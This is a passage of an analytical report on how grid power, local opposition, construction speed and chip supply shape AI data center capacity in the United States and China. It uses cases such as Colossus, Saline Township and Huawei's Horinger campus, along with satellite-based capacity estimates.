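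The auction's planned size was 15 GW. The section on grid statistics estimates that China added that much firm capacity every six or seven weeks in 2025. PJM expects data center demand in its region to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM also has a new fast-track review for plants of at least 250 MW that can start operating within three years, but it will take no more than ten applications a year for two years (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*).

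### Ways around the queue

On-site gas turbines are the most common way to avoid the wait. A company needs a pipeline, an air permit and the machines, and small turbines can arrive on trailers. Small turbines use perhaps 50% more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a large modern gas plant, which also generates power from the turbine's waste heat. Large turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market, had orders and reservations for about 80 GW by the end of 2025, which filled its factories into 2029. Developers have turned to smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells, but backlogs for those are growing too.

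Batteries cannot run a data center for days, but they can let it leave the grid for a few hours when demand peaks. A 1 GW site needs 4 gigawatt-hours of storage to leave the grid for four hours on a hot evening. At roughly $200 per kilowatt-hour, that storage costs $800 million, about as much as a delay of five or six weeks would cost. A company can also slow its chips to use less power. Google signed agreements in 2025 with TVA and an Indiana utility to reduce machine-learning work when demand peaks. Training suits this well, because engineers can pause a run and resume it from a saved copy. The Duke estimate that American grids have 76 GW of unused room depends on many companies agreeing to reduce their grid use when demand peaks.

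Other companies try to connect at a power plant that is already running. Amazon planned to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but in November 2024 FERC rejected a request to raise the connection from 300 to 480 MW. The parties later changed the deal so that the power goes through the grid. FERC's December 2025 order to PJM was meant to set clear rules for data centers that connect at power plants. Connecting at an existing plant can spare a company years of waiting for power lines, but it adds no generation.

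### How Colossus got its power

xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, combined several of these methods in Memphis. It converted a disused appliance factory into Colossus in about four months and began training there in the summer of 2024. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, could at first supply 8 MW, and about 50 MW later that summer. TVA, whose board has to approve any customer above 100 MW, agreed in November to supply 150 MW, and the new substation entered service in May 2025.

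The cluster needed about 300 MW by March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, and the grid could have covered about a sixth of that. Rented gas turbines supplied most of the rest, and Tesla batteries smoothed the swings in the chips' demand. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used aerial photographs to count 35 turbines totaling about 420 MW. None had an air permit. The company and the county treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one for up to a year. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW.

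For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it had bought the site of a former power plant. Mississippi's regulators also let the first units run as temporary equipment. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that such turbines need permits even if they are portable. In March, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the units that had run without permits.

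Without turbines, the company's 150 MW cluster would have waited about eight months for its substation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $550 million, so at that rate the wait would also have cost about $550 million. If power from the turbines cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour more than grid power, running them for those eight months cost an extra $44 million. Any company with chips on hand would make the same choice. This comparison leaves out the harm to people living near the turbines, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides.

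Colossus shows how quickly a company can get power when it has a great deal of money, a willing city and a gas pipeline nearby. Sites still waiting for a substation get less attention, so the famous cases make the American system look faster than it is for most applicants.

### State planning under another name

The federal government now does much that resembles state energy planning. Besides lending money for reactors and calling for an emergency auction, the administration has ordered coal plants in Indiana to stay open, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department also backs making large users "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need, according to *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). But the government mostly lacks the means to carry out a target, which state energy planning also requires. PJM took about six months to turn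 the January request for an auction into a plan, and FERC approved only part of it. FERC would not let PJM cut off data centers because states control retail sales, and PJM could not make anyone build capacity. TVA comes much closer to the Chinese model, since it plans, owns and runs power plants for the federal government. Its approval gave Colossus 150 MW of grid power, but only after the turbines were in place.

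The American system delivers grid power later than China's, and at higher cost. The richest companies have so far faced only short delays because they can pay for turbines and batteries, and the extra cost is small compared with the price of the chips. Households pay part of the cost through capacity prices. Smaller developers, and companies that cannot find turbines, must wait for a grid connection. Avoiding that wait is also getting harder. Turbine factories are booked into 2029, so a company that orders a large gas turbine today may receive it only a year or two before a 55-month grid connection would have been ready.

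## Local opposition and moratoria

A developer that has secured power still needs permission to build. In the United States, this comes mostly from towns and counties, which control zoning, the rules on how owners may use their land. Building a data center on farmland usually requires a vote to change those rules. Many American communities, like Chinese cities, have competed for data centers with subsidies, but a growing number now vote against data centers or adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new permits or grid connections.

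### How much opposition has blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly equals the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups more than doubled early in the year, from 396 to 833. The number then rose only to 843.

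Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that researches AI and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. It describes its work as nonpartisan, and it sells the project-level data, so outsiders cannot easily check the 2026 totals. Its staff collect cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They count a project as blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if its timeline slips while the developer keeps seeking approval.

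An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers May 2024 to March 2025 and lists each case. One project near Phoenix accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion it counts as blocked. The developer, Tract, withdrew that project in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the $14 billion as blocked. One campus in Prince William County, Virginia, accounts for $24.7 billion of the $46 billion in delayed projects. Another delayed project, worth $3 billion, had already won county approval. Data Center Watch cautions that grid access, regulation and market conditions also cause delays.

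Announced values are also a poor guide to computing capacity. A fully equipped site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so $130 billion would buy 3.4 GW. But many announced values exclude the chips. An OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan had an early price of $7 billion for 1.4 GW, and at that rate $130 billion would represent 26 GW. Adding the two quarters together could also double-count projects that opponents held up from January to June.

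The 45 projects in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking then. That share probably overstates how common opposition is, because researchers who search local news for disputes are more likely to find disputed projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites another tracker, Sightline Climate, which had found only nine outright cancellations by February.

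Polls show broad opposition to local data centers. Gallup found that nearly three-quarters of Americans, including over 60% of Republicans, oppose building data centers in their area, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, which does not give the exact question or the sample size. A Heatmap Pro poll found that seven in ten oppose a data center near their home. In an earlier survey that Data Center Watch cites, a majority supported data centers in the abstract, but most were skeptical of projects in their own communities. The Gallup and Heatmap Pro results are therefore better evidence of the opposition a town board will face than of support for a national halt.

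### New York's pause

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop state permits for a year for data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she instead issued an executive order with a threshold of 50 MW, and New York became the first state with a moratorium.

Hochul's main reason for the order was electricity bills. Data centers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 GW by May, and the order states that ordinary customers should not pay for grid upgrades. Hochul also cited water, noise and the loss of land.

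The order relies on the state's power over environmental permits. The Department of Environmental Conservation must hold every application for a discretionary permit (one that officials are free to refuse) unless it was complete before 14 July. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that projects needing only routine registrations can proceed, as can local permitting. Data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or research are exempt. The pause lasts until another department finishes a statewide study of environmental effects. Hochul has said it will take up to a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

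Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW. This is reasonable for a cloud provider but does not help a company that wants to train frontier models. A site just under the limit could run about 32,000 H100s, less than a sixth as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025.

Even so, the pause has had little effect on the country's computing capacity so far. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. Thirty-nine applications for very large data centers were pending in New York when the pause began, but sites that already had permits kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised its estimate for Lake Mariner, an Anthropic site in western New York, from 42 to 210 MW on 31 October.

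*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the legislature's bill was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December. Besides the lower threshold, the bill would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. It would also require them to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicts that Hochul, having gotten most of what she wanted from the order, will veto the bill by the end of the year, which would leave the order in force.

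### Maine's veto

Maine nearly became the first state to enact a data center moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to impose an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more and create a council to study their effects on the grid and electricity prices, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Data Center Watch writes that the state came within one House vote of a ban, probably referring to the attempt to override the veto.

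Maine's bill would have had almost no immediate effect. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the state's planned capacity at less than 5 MW, a quarter of the minimum size for a single project to fall under the ban. They also found that four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centers. A moratorium is easy to pass where nobody plans to build, but a count of moratoria gives those places the same weight as northern Virginia.

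### Saline Township and its Stargate campus

The developer Related Digital wanted to put a data center on 250 acres of a 575-acre site in Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. The data center is for Oracle and OpenAI as part of Stargate, their $500 billion building programme. At 1.4 GW, it would be large enough to train frontier models, though the companies could also use it to serve customers.

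The planning commission opposed the project, and on 10 September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the data center conflicted with the master plan and that the township's fire and emergency services were not prepared for it. Residents also worried about water, electricity bills and the reliability of the grid.

Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, alleging exclusionary zoning. In Michigan, this means that a community unreasonably bars a legitimate use of land. Saline was vulnerable because it had no industrial land. Its attorneys warned that the developer could seek damages, and residents heard about a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. The board settled, and a court entered the agreement on 15 October, five weeks after the vote. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called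 the settlement "the lesser of two evils", Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

The township did win conditions. The developer may not use water for cooling, exceed 55 decibels or expand the facility, and it must pay $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects. These payments were cheap for the developer. They total $14 million, which is about what 16 hours of delay would cost a 1.4 GW site, based on the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

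By February 2026 the developers had paid the utility, DTE Energy, a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of equipment. A resident, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to join the closed case, arguing that the agreement broke the township's zoning rules. The judge refused, partly because she had asked months too late, according to Planet Detroit. In April, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, was still appealing the state's approval of DTE's power contracts. She argued that the heavily redacted documents do not prove the claim that other customers will not pay more, Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported. Construction went ahead anyway. In August the township board approved a property tax break for the project, and a resident challenged that too. In November, *Data center news* (Blitchok, 2026) reported that an Oracle executive had admitted the industry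 mishandled the project's introduction.

Lucas thinks other towns have more room to refuse, and he is probably right about those that already have industrial land. But developers look for gigawatt sites in rural townships with cheap land and small legal budgets.

### Lawsuits, Congress and the November elections

Developers also sue over moratoria. In Gibraltar, Michigan, a city south of Detroit, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty proposed a 100 MW data center on the site of a former steelworks. The city adopted a one-year moratorium, and in August 2026 the companies sued in federal court, claiming that the moratorium had unlawfully halted their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). A moratorium is probably easier to defend if a town adopts it before anyone has applied.

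A ruling against Gibraltar would matter beyond the city, since Interconnected's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* counted 37 active local moratoria, with more in Michigan than in any other state. Towns most often justify them by saying they need to revise their zoning. Opponents of data centers have also gone to court, filing at least three suits against the Prince William County campus by March 2025.

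Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 that would halt construction or upgrades of data centers of 20 MW or more nationwide until federal safeguards are in place. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a federal pause in June. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not endorse one, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026).

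Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, objected that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China" (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). This objection is stronger against a national moratorium than a local one, because a company blocked by a local moratorium can build in the next county. So far the House has passed only a much milder measure, which would require state regulators to consider making data centers cover the cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

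Local elections have stopped data center projects. In 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had backed a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it. In 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who supported an Amazon project.

The November 2026 elections are harder to interpret because governors run on many issues. New York re-elected Hochul four months after she imposed the pause. Blitchok reported that advocacy groups in Michigan expect a statewide moratorium from Jocelyn Benson's incoming administration. That would affect far more planned capacity than Maine's bill, though permits and contracts might protect the Saline project. Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has separately halted work at a Google site.

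The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned data center capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faces new risk after the elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about a quarter of American peak demand and more than five times the growth in data center demand that Goldman Sachs expects between 2025 and 2027. Most of those projects would probably never have opened in any political climate. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requests in Texas alone to be phantom demand. The 191 GW is therefore planned capacity that now depends on unfriendly officials, and only a small part of it is computing that the country would otherwise have had.

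### Why China has few reported disputes

In China, villages own rural land collectively, but local governments can requisition it for development and move the residents. A county such as Horinger, where Huawei has its big site, can therefore assemble land without a rezoning vote like the Saline board's.

News of protests over Chinese data centers is rare, but that is weak evidence that people accept the data centers. Censors remove reports of unrest, and local newspapers answer to the same authorities that try to attract data centers. This year Data Center Watch began covering disputes in Europe, Australia and South Africa, using public records and news reports. The same method would find little in China even if opposition were common.

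Some of the American grievances may be weaker in China. The government sets household electricity prices, so a new data center does not raise families' bills, and Inner Mongolia is thinly populated. Chinese records do show cancellation from above, as when local governments and investors dropped computing projects during the glut.

### What happened to the projects

| Project | Size | What opponents or officials did | Outcome |
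|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, near Phoenix, Arizona | $14 billion | Residents fought the rezoning | Moved to a nearby site |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | 50 MW | Planning commission deferred it | Shrank to a third of the floor space |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | City removed data centers from its zoning code | Blocked |
| Stargate, Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Board refused rezoning | Under construction, with conditions |
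| Stargate, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Over 2 GW | Objections to gas plants and a pipeline | First power delayed to 2029 |

The size of the New Mexico campus is a rough estimate from its planned gas supply, and the delay is SemiAnalysis's forecast. Abandoned projects are the hardest to trace, because a developer who gives up on one town rarely announces whether its next proposal replaces the old one. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that large developers often hold land in several places and withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, so that other counties cannot cite a refusal.

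SemiAnalysis's forecast is the most direct test of how local opposition affects national capacity. Over six months of heavy opposition, SemiAnalysis changed its estimate of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its estimate for rented data centers by less than 5%. It explains that most cancellations are of early proposals without equipment orders or a grid connection. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors and has an interest in defending it, but spending data support its conclusion. American data center construction spending reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Guckes and Bell's *Data Center Report*.

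Construction in 2026 reflects permits from 2024 and 2025, however, so refusals this year would show up around 2028. Proposals are an earlier signal. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that companies proposed sites above 100 MW in the first half of 2026 at about 2025's record pace, while North America's share of the planned power fell from 80% to 64%. If the overall pace was unchanged, North American proposals fell by about a fifth. Opposition may have pushed some projects abroad, although several gigawatt-scale announcements in Europe and the Middle East would have lowered the share anyway. Helen Kou of BloombergNEF, quoted in Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development*, thinks delays are cancelling out the time companies gain from faster ways of getting power.

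Training does not need to be near customers, so a company can move a training site away from local opposition more easily than it can move an ordinary data center. But a gigawatt campus needs new power lines or its own gas plants, which require permits that opponents can contest, and it is too large to stay below a 50 MW threshold. Most projects on Data Center Watch's published list were not known to be training sites.

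No frontier training site is known to have been cancelled because of local opposition. The New Mexico campus is the clearest case of a long delay. Its backers planned to generate their own power and filed for two gas plants in November 2025. Each would have emitted just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State officials doubted that the plants could stay below that level. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July 2026.

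In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May FERC began a full review. On 10 June Oracle was still promising to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved their date for first power to 2029. Opponents caused only part of that delay, since the backers had also chosen a site that depended on a single unbuilt pipeline.

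## What satellite images and building records show has been built

Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment to find out what companies have built, since permits and proposals show only what they hope to build. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. The machines that remove the heat from AI chips are usually too large to fit indoors, so they stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

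### From cooling fans to chips at Horinger

Epoch AI identifies a data center by its cooling units, rows of diesel backup generators and substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China.

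Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers, which can draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space. Cottier and Bye left that zone out and counted four buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West.

To convert cooling equipment into electricity, Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of products. It found that the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area predict how much heat it can remove. The formula is then

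IT power = heat removal per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead covers heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. The result for the four buildings is 286 MW.

The model has done well where analysts could check it. At a Google site in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW for seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the error at a factor of 1.4 or less in 80% of cases, which gives a range of roughly 200 to 400 MW for Horinger. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

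A finished building may still be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans have colored "ghosts" around them. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so only spinning fans leave these traces. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start by December.

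To estimate how much of the buildings' capacity is in use, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This gives about 216 MW for all four buildings, down from 286 MW, and 170 MW for the three in operation.

Huawei has not published what chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from the date each building opened and from estimates of what Huawei was selling four months earlier. By this reasoning the first building holds a mix of two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the others hold only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 of the newer chip and 8,000 of the older one, or about 1,500 watts for each chip with its share of servers and networking. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100:

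105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The 910Bs add little, and the published total is 81,000. Its 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 because the errors in power, occupancy and chip type compound. The estimate is plausible given Huawei's sales. The company had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold roughly one in nine of them.

### Computing per megawatt

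The largest AI data center by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that it has 1.112 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger. Even at the top of Horinger's interval, Colossus 2 would be eight times larger. Its figure is much more certain than Horinger's because SpaceX, which now owns the site, disclosed the chips in its stock market filing. The total is about 440,000 Nvidia chips, which draw about 830 MW.

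Dividing computing capacity by operating IT power shows how much of the gap comes from the chips. The table also includes three other sites that Epoch AI tracks.

| Site | Likely chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
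| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger because it has 5.6 times as many megawatts and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each. The difference between Horinger and Ulanqab is probably an artifact, since Epoch AI assumes nearly the same chips at both. Differences of 10 or 20% are therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

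Companies can build very large sites with less efficient chips. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, uses New Carlisle despite its lower efficiency.

Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but less than half the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assumes that the site runs on Nvidia's reduced-performance H20 chips. H100-equivalents somewhat understate the H20's usefulness because they leave out its fast memory, which helps when a model answers users.

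Estimates of Zhangbei's computing capacity also depend heavily on which chips analysts assume it uses. Epoch AI's chart of record sites still lists it at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, four times the figure in the newer directory entry. The older number probably assumed better chips. An analyst who measures a building's cooling to within 40% can still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of four.

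Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's rate would take about 2.3 GW of IT power, 1.4 GW more than Colossus 2 uses. At the 2025 pace, China adds that much firm capacity in four or five days. The extra electricity would cost about $650 million a year at the price expected in Zhongwei, less than 2% of the $35.8 billion that Colossus 2 cost to build. The chips would be much harder to get, because matching Colossus 2 would take almost 1.5 million 910Cs, far more than Huawei had sold to all its customers by March 2026. Adding the 600,000 or so 910Bs it had also sold would still not be enough.

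### Ulanqab and the gigawatt projects

The largest Chinese campus in the table is in Ulanqab and belongs to VNET, a data center landlord. VNET says it was built for large language models and training-related work. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the likely owner and user of the chips, but calls this speculative. Four buildings were running by December 2025. Epoch AI expects the first nine to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in the second half of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now. VNET plans to build three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036.

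Two Chinese AI developers have gigawatt projects of their own. One of them, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has finished a 1 GW data center and switched on part of it, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The data center uses only Chinese chips, probably Huawei's, and Z.ai will train its models there. A US blacklist bars the company from buying Nvidia chips.

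If Z.ai's chips need as much power as those at Horinger, filling the site would take 550,000 to 670,000 of them, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips to all customers in 2025, so it makes sense that Z.ai has turned on only part of the site, and most of the building may stay empty for some time. Z.ai operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips. It reportedly trained GLM-5.2, which topped the rankings of openly downloadable models in June 2026, entirely on Huawei hardware.

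TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. China Daily reports only talks, without a commitment. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users) and has no current plans to train models on them.

Each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, based on the values Epoch AI uses for a planned sixth building at Horinger. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would then come to about 78,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has today, and would need around 280 MW. No chips have been reported for the rest of the planned gigawatt. It would therefore be wrong to call the site a gigawatt cluster or a training cluster, and DeepSeek will presumably train its next model on chips elsewhere.

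Envision, an energy company, is building a campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab for two internet companies that it has not named. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes four phases totaling 800 MW, next to wind farms and batteries that Envision also builds. SemiAnalysis researchers visited in September and found that the first 120 MW had taken less than a year to build and cost a fifth as much as comparable American projects.

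That cost advantage matters more than cheap electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs $12 billion for buildings, land and power equipment, and $26 billion for servers and networking. The one-fifth figure almost certainly covers only the buildings, land and power equipment, in which case a Chinese developer saves about $9.6 billion per gigawatt, or a quarter of the total investment. Cheaper electricity saves at most 1.4% of the investment a year.

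### Counting the whole country

SemiAnalysis has also counted Chinese data centers building by building. Everlyn and colleagues expect China to have over 24 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 GW in the United States, about 15 GW in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These figures include both ordinary and AI data centers. China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power connections than in AI clusters. It would have 43% as much data center capacity, but its largest known AI campus has about 11% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

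Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing records. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

Different definitions widen the spread further. SemiAnalysis's 24 GW excludes about 20 GW of projects with completion dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including them would triple the total, and counting total site power instead of IT power can add another 40%. Counting only capacity in use would lower the estimate to about 7 GW if the reported 20 to 30% use of state-backed centers were taken as a national average. These choices alone could produce estimates of about 100 GW and 7 GW, a gap of about fourteen times, for the same set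 of projects.

SemiAnalysis's total of 24 GW is a quarter lower than Rystad's count for a year earlier. It is also hard to reconcile with the 22 GW that Chinese computing drew on average in 2025, because the data centers would have had to run at almost full capacity even though many were half empty. SemiAnalysis probably counts only IT power and leaves out many small server rooms, while the consumption figure includes both cooling and those rooms. The 24 GW would then measure large modern facilities well but underestimate everything else.

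A rough calculation suggests that advanced AI chips take up a modest part of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. At Horinger's rate, they would need about 4 GW. The real figure could be higher, because some are H20s, which deliver less computing per megawatt, or lower, because the smuggled chips deliver more, but either way it would be less than half of the country's data center capacity.

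### Building speed, and what arrives last

Chinese developers routinely finish a 100 MW facility within a year, a speed Everlyn and colleagues attribute to ample power, available labor and a lack of public protest. Many use modular construction, in which factories make large sections of the data center and crews assemble them on site. Tencent was on its third generation of modular designs in 2014, while American builders are only now adopting the approach on a large scale.

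Epoch AI's dated images show that Colossus 2, the American record holder, was built faster than any Chinese campus for which such images exist, despite slow grid connections in the United States. It went from land clearing to its first 239 MW in under eight months and reached 946 MW in about 16, though SpaceX's xAI started with an existing building there. In Ulanqab, VNET took 15 months from clearing the land to running its first building and 20 months to reach 221 MW. At Horinger, Huawei took 20 months to run its first 42 MW and 34 months to reach 170 MW.

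The order in which the parts of Colossus 2 arrived is more informative than the total construction time, because it suggests that power was the last thing xAI was waiting for. An image from September 2025 shows 121 chillers installed, enough to cool 200 MW, while several of the gas turbines across the state line were in place but not yet fully connected. By the next image, six weeks later, workers had apparently connected the turbines, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster's start to that time.

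At Horinger, one South zone building was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but it did not start running until about May 2026, some 15 months later. A West zone building looked complete in June 2026 and showed no sign of operation in August. A shortage of chips, a shortage of customers, unfinished work indoors or a late power line could explain both delays. The images do not show which was the cause, but a lack of chips is the most natural explanation because Huawei owns the campus and makes the chips. Chinese law and geography did not stop Huawei from getting land and buildings.

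The largest clusters are in the United States, where companies wait years for grid connections and pay extra for turbines, not in the country with the most spare electricity. This is evidence against the claim that power decides who can train frontier models. Everlyn and colleagues point to export restrictions as the constraint on Chinese chip supply, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. China gains little from being able to power more data centers when it lacks the chips to fill those it has already built.

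The evidence against a more modest version of the claim is weaker. The 2.5-fold electricity penalty of Horinger's chips would be a serious obstacle in northern Virginia but is a small one in Inner Mongolia. Abundant power also lets Chinese companies prepare sites before they have the chips, as Z.ai has done, and those sites would be valuable if chip supply improved suddenly. The images also don't show what American companies would have built if power had been easy to get, which might have put them even further ahead.

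In August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site in Nebraska. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, a lag of two years. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million.

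### Chips abroad and sites that nobody has found

Chinese companies also train and run models on chips in other countries, which a survey of buildings in China would miss. Renting these chips is legal in many cases. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance rented capacity in Norway from the British company Nscale and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s are equivalent to only about 5,000 H100s, but the overseas market is much larger. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas capacity that big Chinese internet companies lease to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW now. These figures exclude hundreds of thousands of chips that the companies rent from Western cloud providers.

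If half of the 2 GW were used for Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that half would provide almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than fourteen times as many as Horinger has. Some of the leased space surely holds ordinary servers, so this is only an indication of scale. But it suggests that Chinese companies' foreign sites may have more computing capacity than all of the Chinese campuses in the table. The foreign sites use the host countries' electricity, so China's planners had no part in supplying it.

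The largest known AI site outside the United States is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, it has 473 MW of IT power, more than twice as much as Ulanqab, and about 490,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists no user for it. If the tenants are Chinese, the largest cluster available to a Chinese company is outside China.

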